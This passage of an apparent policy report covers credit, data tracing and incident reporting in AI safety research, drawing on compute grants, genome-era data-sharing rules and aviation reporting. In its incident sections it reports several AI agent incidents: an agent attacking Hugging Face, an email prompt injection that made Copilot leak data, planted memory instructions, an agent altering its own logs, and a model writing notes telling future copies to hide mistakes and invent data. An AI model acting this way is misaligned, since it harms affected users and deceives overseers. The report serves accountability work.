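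Projects in the first call had six months, and the principal investigator was expected to send two paragraphs after one month, another two after three months and a three-page report at the end. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* gives projects 12 months and sets the second update at six. Both sets of instructions say researchers are "expected" to report, but the 2025 presentation calls the reports required. The reports also matter to a team that runs out of hours, because the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells researchers who want more to explain how they used the first allocation and how far they have got with their original plan before the provider decides.

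The pilot's firmest rule is that all results must be open and publishable, because the public pays for much of the programme. This suits most academic work but could be a problem for safety researchers who look for ways to attack AI models. CAIS supported a paper on automatically bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. The researchers could publish it, but a team that found a more dangerous attack might want to warn developers privately and keep the method secret. The detector team would have a milder problem, since it can publish its code but not the laboratory's logs. Columbia's summary asks researchers to release their products "to the extent possible", which seems to allow them to withhold such material.

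The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is stricter about credit. According to the University of Stuttgart, successful applicants must acknowledge the supercomputer in their publications, submit a report and, for regular or very large allocations, publish their results in the scientific literature. EuroHPC JU says a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for its Regular Access calls by scientific and technical excellence.

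The report is due within three months after the allocation ends. IZUM, which runs the Vega supercomputer in Slovenia, warns that a missing report may disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group, so colleagues have a good reason to remind the author. This rule probably works better than an emailed reminder, but it is hard on a doctoral student whose next project depends on a report that someone else never wrote.

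Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) combines the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol with Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) cited a £1 billion commitment to expand the country's compute capacity twenty-fold in five years. Isambard-AI's documentation includes grant terms from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. UKRI's *Schedule 1* allows the funder to publish information about awards and share data with third parties, for instance to support outcome reporting through the online system Researchfish.

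Some British allocations are too small or too early to judge by their papers. The Gateway route, as Startup Networks described it, offers no money but up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. It is meant partly to help first-time users and to let teams test code before a larger application. A team that discovers its code won't run efficiently on a supercomputer has nothing to publish, but it has used the route well because it has avoided wasting a larger allocation.

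Companies usually give credits for their own services instead of time on a shared cluster. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning AI models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suitable topics include safeguards that survive later training, and the company said negative results could be useful too.

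Thinking Machines Lab has published the full conditions in its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026). Researchers may spend the credits only on the approved proposal, and unused credits expire after a year. The company encourages researchers to publish under an open licence and claims no ownership of their work. But they need its written approval before publishing anything that uses or is based on its materials, or that refers to the company. Since those materials include components of its services, the rule could cover nearly every paper the grants support.

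Under the same rule, authors may acknowledge the programme only with the company's approval and in wording it has approved. But the company may use participants' names in its marketing without telling them, and may use their work to train and improve its own products.

A company has fair reasons to check how a paper describes it, since authors might reveal confidential details or imply an endorsement. But the terms set no deadline for the decision and don't limit the grounds for refusal. If a grantee found that anyone could strip the safeguards from the company's own open-weight model for a few dollars, the company could prevent publication, and readers would not know that the paper existed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI protects unfavourable findings better. A university with enough bargaining power could ask for better terms, because a separate agreement overrides the standard ones.

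The Kempner Institute at Harvard University, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, is a useful comparison because it mostly lends GPUs to its own researchers. Under guidelines approved in June 2024, it requires faculty to report each year on the projects they ran and to link to the resulting papers, code and data.

| Programme | What the provider requests or encourages | What it requires |
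|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Thanks, in suggested wording | Approved safety projects only; updates at each review; consent to publicity |
| NAIRR pilot | Public release of code, data and other products where possible | Progress and final reports; open and publishable results |
| EuroHPC Regular Access | Not stated | Thanks in publications; a final report; published results |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Publication | Approved research only; an open licence for published work; company approval for many papers and for thanks |
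| Kempner Institute | Not stated | Research that fits its mission; an annual report; open results, with some exceptions for data |

A provider's ability to enforce a condition depends on what it can still withhold. CAIS can close an account during a project. EuroHPC asks for its final report after the team has finished with the machine, so it needs a threat about future proposals. Papers often appear a year or more after the experiments, when the authors may have changed jobs and no longer need the provider. Acknowledgements are therefore harder to enforce than progress reports, regardless of the terms.

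### Finding papers that don't thank the provider

A provider that searches only for its name in acknowledgements will miss authors who forgot it, misspelled it or thanked "our university's computing staff". CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried a more reliable method between 2022 and 2025 with CHORUS, an organisation that tracks publications for research funders. CSIRO told research teams to give the facility's name and funder identifier, plus a grant identifier if they had one, in both their acknowledgements and the journal's submission system. Publishers then passed the details to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, where CHORUS could match papers to facilities automatically.

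This solves the spelling problem but adds steps at which the record can get lost. As an illustration, if authors name the facility 90% of the time, enter the identifiers correctly 90% of the time and use a publisher that passes them on 90% of the time, the automatic search finds only 73% of the papers. The share may be lower for machine learning papers, because many researchers in the field post their papers online or submit them to conferences that don't collect such identifiers.

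Providers can also ask users to report their own outputs. New Zealand's research computing service, NeSI, asked for papers, talks and even unfinished manuscripts to be entered in an online portal. NeSI's *Acknowledgement and Publication* said this was to demonstrate the benefits of its services. Self-reports can catch papers that don't acknowledge the provider, but they can also include papers that barely used its services, since researchers who want more GPUs have an incentive to submit a long list.

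With two separate lists, a provider can estimate how many papers are missing from both. Ecologists use the same trick to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that a search of acknowledgements finds 60 papers, user reports list 50, and 40 papers are on both lists. The search has found 40 of the 50 reported papers, or 80%. If it found the same share of all papers, the total would be

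60 ÷ 0.8 = 75

The two lists together contain 70 papers, so about five are missing from both. This estimate assumes that reporting a paper and thanking the provider in it are unrelated. But conscientious authors probably do both and careless ones neither, so more than five papers are likely missing.

A compute provider can also control where the results appear. For large projects that reserve many GPUs, the Kempner Institute distributes the code, data and trained models through its own online accounts. Anyone who downloads these releases can see where they came from, and the institute doesn't have to search for them. A university might accept this from an institute on its own campus, but would probably be less willing to let an outside company handle its releases.

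### What a paper count leaves out

At the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety reported that its cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had received more than 4,000 citations. It counted 77 of the papers as new that year, leaving 32 from earlier years. The rise may reflect better use of the cluster, but papers take time to appear, so some of the 2024 papers probably used GPU-hours from 2023.

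The totals give an average of about 37 citations per paper, though a few famous papers could account for most of them. They also don't show how much compute each paper used. If the cluster already had 256 GPUs in 2024, it could have supplied an average of at most about 29,000 GPU-hours for each of that year's 77 papers. A team that used 200 GPU-hours to redraw a graph and a team that used 200,000 to train its models would each add one paper to the count.

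The count also doesn't separate papers by outside researchers who borrowed CAIS's compute from papers by CAIS's own staff. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded CAIS, co-wrote several papers on its list of supported work. It is fine for a nonprofit to use its own machines, but a donor who wants to help researchers elsewhere would need to know how many of the papers came from outside CAIS.

A bigger difficulty is that a paper can use a cluster without depending on it. Suppose three teams thank the same provider:

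- The first had spare GPUs at its university and used the cluster because its queue was shorter. Without the cluster, its paper would have appeared a few weeks later.
- The second would otherwise have tested a smaller model and published a less convincing paper.
- The third could not have started its project at all.

The provider counts three papers, but two of them would have existed without it. If the first team also used credits from a company and a university machine, three providers will each count its paper, and anyone who adds up their figures will count that paper three times. A count can also understate what a provider achieved. If a team used the provider's GPUs to show that a popular safety method doesn't work but couldn't get the result published, the count leaves that result out, even though it could have saved other teams months.

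These errors affect research more seriously if providers use the counts to decide who gets more compute. Suppose a team can use 40,000 GPU-hours for either ten small studies of 4,000 hours each or one large study. Each study has a 60% chance of leading to a paper, and the large study's paper would be worth 15 times as much to the field as a paper from a small one.

| | Ten small studies | One large study |
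|---|---|---|
| Expected number of papers | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expected value to the field | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of having no paper at renewal | About 1 in 10,000 | 40% |

The large study is the better use of the GPUs, but a team that needs its access renewed would be foolish to choose it. To match the small studies' expected number of papers, the large study would have to be ten times as likely to produce one, which is impossible because its chance is already 60%.

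Frequent reviews add to the pressure. At the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a ten-month study will go through at least two reviews before it has any results, and will need an extension to finish. CAIS also gives lower priority to runs that need many GPUs, though staff can make exceptions. This is a sensible way to stop one team from holding up everyone else, but some safety questions can be answered only with large models.

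CAIS considers each team's new proposal and update, as well as its output count, when deciding whether to renew access. In the update, a team can explain that a large experiment is going well or that it learned something from a failed one. How much this helps depends on whether staff have time to read hundreds of updates or rely on the publication list instead.

A provider could reduce the bias by asking each team for its best one or two results, however many papers it has published. It could also judge progress against the original plan, as the NAIRR pilot does when researchers ask for more hours. A large study that is on schedule would then count in the team's favour before it produces a paper.

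The NAIRR Pilot also posts the title, abstract and lead researcher of every project it supports, so readers can look for projects that never led to a paper, which they can't do with a list of successes. If providers added the GPU-hours each project used, donors could see how much compute went to work that failed or was never published. But researchers who expect outsiders to count their failures may propose only projects that are sure to succeed.

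## Tracing data and results back to their contributors

A compute provider can count the GPU-hours it lends. Data are harder to track because other people copy, merge and edit them after release. A researcher who shares a dataset may get no credit for a paper that relied on it, and a reader who spots a strange result in that paper may be unable to find out where the result came from. Both need a trace, a chain of records that leads from a result back to the people and data behind it.

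### What a trace contains

Suppose the university team releases version 3 of its detector of unsafe agent behaviour. A full trace would combine several records:

| Record | For the detector | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifier, such as an ORCID iD | The fellow's permanent number | Which of two researchers with the same name did the work? |
| Grant identifier | The foundation's number for the award | Which papers came from this grant? |
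| Dataset identifier, such as a DOI | A permanent link to a description of the logs | Where are the data now that the website has moved? |
| Version record | "Release 2" of the logs, with a fingerprint of the file | Which edition did the team use? |
| Licence or agreement | Confidential, for use in the detector only | What may the next user do? |
| Data citation | An entry in the paper's reference list | Who gets credit that citation indexes can count? |
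| Log of use | Logs 1–400 trained version 2, and logs 1–650 trained version 3 | Which results does a faulty log affect? |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, so two people can check that they have the same data without sending it to each other.

If the laboratory withdraws log 512 because it contains a customer's name, the team can see from the record of use that it must retrain version 3 but not version 2. Without that record, the team would have to retrain both or guess.

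### Where traces break

Many attempts to trace a result back to its data get no further than a promise to share. Medical journals often ask authors to state whether others can have their data, and a common answer is that the data are available on reasonable request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 replied, and 123 (about 7%) supplied the data. Some of the others may have had good reasons, such as patients' privacy, but their papers were already published, so they lost nothing by ignoring the request.

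Putting the data in a public repository at the time of publication avoids this problem, and authors may benefit too. *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data* (Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 530,000 articles from two publishers. Articles that linked to data in a repository had up to 25% more citations than the study's statistical model would otherwise predict. This is a correlation, and careful or well-funded teams may be more likely both to deposit data and to write papers that others cite. The extra citations also go to the article, so they don't help someone who built the dataset but isn't an author.

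Merging datasets can hide contributors even when everyone cites properly. For example, a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI models) might combine 40 datasets. If the paper introducing it cites all 40 and 500 later papers cite only the benchmark, a researcher who wrote one of the datasets gets one citation to show an employer, compared with 500 for the team that merged them.

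Someone might also download the benchmark, correct 30 wrong answers and upload it again under the same name. Two laboratories could then report scores that seem to come from the same test but don't. If the original makers later find another mistake, their correction won't reach the copy. If each paper gave the version number and fingerprint of the benchmark it used, readers could tell the versions apart.

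Forum posts can also be hard to trace, because their author can edit or delete them after other people have used the ideas. Citing a post with its date and a link to an archived copy takes a minute, but many researchers don't think of a post as something to cite.

Data is hardest to trace to its contributors once someone has trained a model on it. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't include a list of sources. A developer could retrain the model without one dataset to see what changed, but doing this for thousands of datasets would cost far too much. Some benchmark makers add a unique string of characters to their files so that they can later test whether a model was trained on them, but this fails if a copy leaves out the string. And if a second model is trained on the first one's answers, its developer may never have handled the original data. The only dependable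 record is the list of sources that the first developer made before training.

### Three bargains in biology

Biologists have tried very different rules for what people owe when they share or use data.

| Arrangement | What users owe | Whose compliance the organisers watch | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda principles (human genome) | Very little beyond ordinary scientific courtesy | The laboratories that produce the data | Exclusion from the project |
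| GISAID (virus sequences) | Thanks to the source laboratories, an effort to work with them, and no passing data to outsiders | Users | Loss of access |
| Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (brain scans and other patient data) | The consortium's name on every paper | Users | Loss of access |

#### Bermuda: release first

The Human Genome Project's promise to release gene sequences within 24 hours came from biologists who studied a worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how worm laboratories shared unfinished maps to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. Two of their leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed doing the same for the human genome at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda. Large centres would post any stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters on their websites, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public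 databases immediately. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, nobody would get early access to the data.

The principles relied on funding and membership more than on credit. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing and required rapid release in their grants. Waterston recalled that only public data counted towards the project's genome. From 1997, a centre could reserve new regions to sequence only up to about three times the amount it had released the year before.

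Even so, daily release was partly an aspiration, and some centres released data only quarterly in 1997. The German research ministry let its laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. American officials warned that this meant Germany was not really taking part in the project. By 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories, and it later said it couldn't trace any patents to the privileged access. Japan never wrote the principles into its policy, but its funding agency informally let the leading scientist follow them.

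Some scientists thought a day was too short to check their work. Maynard Olson, a prominent geneticist, said he needed longer than that just to tell whether a machine was running properly. The Sanger Centre, Sulston's laboratory, dealt with this by labelling early data as incomplete and keeping them separate from finished sequences, so users could decide how far to trust each version.

Credit was harder to settle. Laboratories worried about junior researchers, whose careers depended on publishing the first analysis of their data. From 1998 to 2003 the project repeatedly revised its guidance on how users could publish while being fair to the people who produced the sequences. Later projects brought back a limited head start. The producers of ENCODE, a catalogue of the working parts of the genome, asked for up to nine months to publish the first genome-wide analyses. *A User's Guide to the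 Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* makes clear that anyone could publish on one or a few genes straight away.

People don't always respect such head starts. In a small study of dbGaP, a US database of genetic and health data, two researchers reported that users of their data had published before the agreed date. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* recommends that journals and funders help enforce these dates, because a warning after publication comes too late for the contributors to publish first.

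The best measurement of how openness affected reuse comes from genes that Celera, the project's commercial rival, sequenced first. Celera restricted their use for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. This is good evidence against restrictive intellectual property, but it doesn't show that asking users for an acknowledgement would have had a similar effect.

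#### GISAID: access in return for recognition

Funders could insist on the Bermuda principles because they paid the laboratories, but they had no such leverage over governments with samples of dangerous influenza viruses. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad, partly because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford.

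GISAID, an influenza database that opened in 2008, tried to reassure such contributors. Its founder, Peter Bogner, recruited lawyers who had worked with him on intellectual property in broadcasting, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*. Their agreement lets contributors keep ownership of the data they share. *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* reports that users get free access but must acknowledge the source and, where appropriate, engage with the scientists who produced the data.

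Before starting the 2025 vaccine study *A vaccine central in A(H5) influenza antigenic space confers broad immunity*, the researchers announced their plans on GISAID's website. They promised to share the study's synthetic genes, viruses and ferret antibodies with the laboratories that had contributed sequences. For a laboratory preparing for an outbreak, these materials could be more useful than a citation.

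In *GISAID*, Shu and McCauley (2017) described the database as an effective and trusted way to share even unpublished influenza data. McCauley co-chaired GISAID's scientific council at about that time, so he was not a neutral judge. Laboratories gave GISAID more than 15 million coronavirus sequences during the Covid-19 pandemic, so its terms didn't put everyone off. But many of these laboratories were also under pressure to share, and nobody knows how many would have used a database with no conditions. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* fairly describes the dilemma that unrestricted archives permit the widest use, including commercial use, but help only if laboratories feel comfortable uploading to them.

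GISAID's terms also make some reuse harder, because users can't pass the data to anyone without an account. For example, *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, a 2025 study of coronavirus variants, could publish its code and a list of the sequences it used but not the sequences themselves. This restriction keeps the data traceable, since every new user must get it from GISAID and accept the same terms, but it also prevents anyone from publishing a cleaned-up copy.

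The duty to engage with contributors is vague enough to cause disputes. Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID sequences from the Wuhan market linked to early Covid-19 cases, and in March 2023 an international group found them. The group offered to collaborate, but released an analysis before the Chinese team had published its paper. GISAID accused the group of breaking its terms and temporarily suspended its members' access. The members denied any breach. When one organisation runs the database, interprets the rules and decides who gets access, scientists who disagree with it have few places to appeal.

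#### ADNI: a consortium on every byline

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has collected brain scans and other data from volunteers in North America since 2004. Approved researchers can use the data without waiting for ADNI's own scientists to publish. In return, its data use agreement requires them to add "for the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative" after the authors' names and link to a list of its investigators. A footnote explains that these investigators provided data but didn't take part in the analysis or writing.

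Researchers have used ADNI data in thousands of papers, and naming ADNI in the byline makes these papers easier to find than an acknowledgment would. ADNI also asks to check manuscripts before authors submit them to a journal, when a missing name is still easy to fix. This check should lead to better compliance than a request on a website, though it takes up authors' time.

The byline probably matters less for attracting contributions, because grants pay the clinics that scan the volunteers. The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies shares similar brain scans and asks users only for an acknowledgement and a citation. But the two projects differ in other ways, so comparing them wouldn't show the effect of the byline alone. The byline also conflicts with the usual rule in medicine that authors must approve a paper and answer for its contents. An investigator on ADNI's list could appear in the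 record of a paper that she has never read and would disagree with. Because the list is the same for every paper, it gives equal recognition to someone who designed the scans and someone who helped at one clinic for a year.

A frontier laboratory can refuse to share its incident logs, much as a government can refuse to share virus samples, so it may need terms like GISAID's. A university team that depends on one foundation is more like a grant-funded genome centre, and could more easily accept a rule like Bermuda's for its own code and test results.

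### Forty reasonable requests

Access conditions that seem light for one dataset add up when a researcher uses several. *Benefits and barriers in the design of harmonized access agreements* compared seven agreements for biomedical data. All seven required an acknowledgement, four required a final report, and four gave the data's producers the first chance to publish an analysis of the whole dataset.

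Now suppose a team wants to build the safety benchmark that merges 40 datasets. For each one, somebody must read the terms, ask for access, describe the intended use and record how to thank the source. At two hours each, this takes

40 × 2 = 80 hours

or two working weeks before any research starts. Two hours is optimistic for sensitive data. *Ten simple rules for using public biological data for your research* warns that the user's legal and financial offices may have to take part, and that the two institutions may need to sign an agreement. If final reports were as common as in the seven biomedical agreements, the team would also owe about 23 of them.

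Refusals add up too. If each request independently has a 95% chance of success, the team should expect to lose only two of the 40 datasets, but its chance of getting all of them is 13%. A team with a deadline will probably drop the datasets that are slowest to clear, which may well include the logs of real incidents, since laboratories guard those most closely. The benchmark would then consist mainly of invented cases, and a good score would be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use.

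No single owner has much reason to fix this, because each owner's dataset adds only two hours of checking. A common licence would help most. If 30 of the datasets used one licence that the team already understood, checking each might take five minutes. The total would fall from 80 hours to 22.5, with 20 of those spent on the other ten datasets.

The team could also publish one citation for the whole collection. ENCODE asks people who use its data to cite a single article, which is simple for users but doesn't show whose data they used. GISAID improves on this by letting users give any selection of sequences one permanent identifier. Anyone can look up the identifier, even without an account, and see every laboratory that contributed. The Canadian study used such an identifier to credit all its sources in a single line.

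A single citation still leaves most contributors with little to show an employer, who would have to look up the identifier to find their names. Citation indexes could help by reporting indirect use. The researcher who wrote one-fortieth of the questions would then have one direct citation and 500 indirect ones. The indexes would need to keep the two counts separate, because otherwise anyone could inflate their record by getting a tiny dataset into a popular collection.

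Owners could also drop some conditions and rely on good manners, but this has limits. The organisers of dbGaP encouraged users to contact the researchers who had collected the data and displayed the researchers' contact details prominently, yet fewer than 20% of users in the small study contacted them. That may be fine if contact is only a courtesy, but it is a problem if the researchers know about a fault in the data that they haven't written down.

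### Finding the agent behind an incident

Investigators, by contrast, need traces to find out which AI system caused an event and who was responsible for it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the public learned five days later that the agents were OpenAI's, and only because OpenAI said so. GovAI has since recommended that reporting rules require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions.

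One way to trace an agent's actions to its developer is to give the agent an identifier that the developer has digitally signed. A website could record the identifier when the agent visits and later ask the developer what happened. This would have been useful when Anthropic's model filed real visa applications by mistake, because officials could have seen whose agent was filling in the form. It would be much less useful for an agent that had broken out of a test, because the agent might not present an identifier or could use a stolen one. Anyone running a freely downloadable model could also leave the identifier out.

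An identifier for the agent isn't always enough to trace an action, because agents often act through people's accounts. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. That agent gives the job to a second one, which deletes the company's financial records using the employee's login. The computer's logs will show only that the employee deleted them.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, therefore want reports to record the identity behind each tool use and who delegated the task to whom. With those records, investigators could tell whether the employee gave a bad instruction, the first agent passed it on wrongly, or the second agent exceeded its permissions. The paper draws on 23 experts and focuses on attacks against agents, but it notes that the same details could help when an agent is the attacker.

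*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every incident report give the exact model and system version, along with settings that affect its answers. Without these, nobody can reliably rerun the events or tell whether two incidents involved the same system. Few of the public disclosures in IT Brew's ledger included these details.

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep full logs of what went into and out of an agent, including its written reasoning, the web pages it read and the results of its tools. Their example is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that meant a malicious email could make it reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but public notices didn't explain why the model obeyed the email. It might have mistaken the hidden command for a user's request, or recognised it as suspicious and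 followed it anyway. A developer would need different fixes for these two failures, and the logs could help tell them apart. The logs might not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

### How long to keep the logs

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. The median delay before disclosure in IT Brew's ledger was 70 days, so a developer that first heard about a problem from the disclosure would often have found its logs gone, though one that noticed the problem early could have saved them.

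EU law requires logs from certain AI systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short. An attacker could plant a false instruction in an agent's memory in January that has no effect until September. By then the developer might have deleted the log that shows where the instruction came from. The EU rules they discuss also don't specify that logs must cover changes to memory, so that log may never have existed.

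Keeping everything forever would be expensive and put users' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that developers extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend users' money. This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on recognising which uses are risky before anything goes wrong.

Investigators also don't need to publish everything they collect. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a developer should store from what it should disclose. If developers had to disclose everything they stored, an attacker could cause an incident at a rival company to force its secrets into a public report. Removing names may not be enough to prevent this, because if only one company runs scheduling agents in hospitals, the words "hospital scheduling agent" identify it.

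### One record, credit and blame

The fellow who labelled the detector's training logs wants the trace to include her name. A future employer could then see that she did the labelling if the detector works, but the same entry would also identify her as the person who made the mistake if a wrong label causes it to miss a serious attack.

In the prototype that Guo and colleagues built for research by AI agents, each participant has a profile with its responsibilities and reputation, and the reputation can influence who gets later tasks. This could reward reliable people and agents who would otherwise go unnoticed. But one well-documented mistake could also harm a participant's prospects more than several unrecorded ones.

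The genome scientists had the same worry. One of them told the 1996 Bermuda meeting that many colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the previous two weeks. Elbert Branscomb, who led the US Department of Energy's genome institute, later described the resulting peer pressure as "punishment by public humiliation". But exposure also helped the project, because centres agreed to exchange raw data and look for errors in each other's work.

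The sharing inequality from earlier can include this risk. If p is the chance that someone traces a harmful error to the contributor, and L is what the contributor would then lose, sharing is worthwhile when

b + qr − pL > c

In the earlier example, the left side was 11.2 and the cost was 10, so the laboratory shared. A 5% chance of losing 30 lowers the left side to 9.7, so the laboratory no longer shares, although its expected credit hasn't changed. More thorough tracing can raise both q and p, so it may encourage contributors who expect mostly praise and discourage those who hold the most embarrassing data.

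A contributor can also reduce p by keeping worse records. A laboratory that deletes its logs after a week will have less to explain than one that keeps them for a year, even if the second is safer. Rules that reward openness but leave record-keeping to each company therefore put companies that keep careful records at a disadvantage. To address this, GovAI proposes specifying what developers must preserve and testing safe harbours, which promise lighter treatment to developers who report early and honestly.

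Developers could also keep the public record of credit separate from the evidence of what went wrong. The detector's web page might list its contributors, data sources and versions, while the raw logs stay in a restricted archive that only investigators can open. The laboratory could publish cryptographic fingerprints of the logs on the day it stores them, to show that nobody has altered them since. The fingerprints can't show that the logs were complete to begin with. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent might change its own logs to hide what it did, so a separate system that the agent can't edit would have to record them first.

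## Pooled incident data: named, confidential and anonymous reports

An incident report that identifies the organisation responsible mostly brings that organisation blame. A laboratory that admits its AI agents broke into another company's systems may earn some respect for its candour, but it also gives journalists a story, customers a reason to leave and opposing lawyers evidence.

In the last version of the sharing inequality, b + qr − pL > c, credit arrived with probability q and blame with probability p. When a report carries the laboratory's name, the two arrive together. That makes p equal to q, and the laboratory reports when

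b + q(r − L) > c

Here q is the chance that outsiders learn who filed the report, r is the credit for candour, and L is the loss from lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. Preparing the report costs c. The laboratory gains b even if its name stays secret, for example because an authority helps it contain the problem.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b = 2, r = 1, L = 6 and c = 1. For a named report with q = 0.9, the left side is 2 + 0.9 × (1 − 6) = −2.5, so the laboratory withholds the report. For a protected report with q = 0.1, the left side is 2 + 0.1 × (1 − 6) = 1.5, so the laboratory files it.

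A higher q made sharing research findings more attractive, but the laboratory reports an incident only if q is below 0.2. More credit could persuade it to file the named report, but r would have to rise from 1 to almost 5. Cutting L from 6 to 2 would also be enough. Reporting systems therefore tend to hide the reporter's identity, limit the penalty or get the information from someone with less to lose.

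### Databases built from the news

A database built from news coverage doesn't need the laboratory's consent. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports by October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor. Anyone can read these collections, but they contain only incidents that journalists covered.

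Abraham and colleagues measured the resulting bias for self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the news-based database never recorded more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the department recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

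They also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as rapidly growing risk or risk that was steady and under control. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the database, which includes some incidents outside California, and monthly counts this small are bound to be noisy. Reading the articles worked better than counting them because it showed when Waymo and Cruise had expanded their fleets.

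According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a rising incident count has at least three possible causes: AI systems may be causing harm more often per use, people may be using them more, or witnesses may be more likely to report what they see. For example, if use of a chatbot doubles and the share of harmful conversations that reach the news rises from 10% to 15%, the database will show three times as many incidents, even if each conversation is as safe as before.

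News-based collections also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests, so most of the estimated total presumably came from the other three, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users. One company's decision to publish a figure can therefore change the apparent size of a problem more than years of news stories.

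Companies can also supply percentages that outsiders can't calculate. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling its future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the notes appeared in about 2% of the model's internal summaries. A journalist might have learned of one such note, but not how many summaries lacked one. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases also rarely include an agent's written reasoning, because companies seldom volunteer such sensitive material.

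### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then invited pilots to report such events. But the FAA could suspend their licences, so confessing to the agency was risky. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it.

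1. The reporter describes the event on a form and puts a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They stamp the strip with the date and return it, keeping no record of the name.
4. They remove other identifying details, such as the airline and exact date, before adding selected reports to a public database.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a mistake another way, the stamped strip can still spare the pilot a fine or suspension, but only if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. In the inequality, NASA lowers q and the FAA's promise lowers L.

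The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. This shows that people will report their own mistakes under these conditions, but not how many would do so without immunity, because no experiment has tested this. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file, and those who never noticed their mistake can't report it.

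Prime Minister Lawrence Wong named aviation as a model when he proposed an international trial scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. But aviation has hundreds of thousands of people who could report incidents, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Removing names from reports therefore protects a pilot's identity far better than an AI company's.

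The FAA's promise also protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI expect companies to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives individual reporters some protection. It requires large developers to provide an internal channel for employees to report serious dangers anonymously, and it protects employees who take such concerns to state or federal authorities. These protections cover catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so an engineer who noticed a minor escape from a test environment might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, although outside firms help to test AI models.

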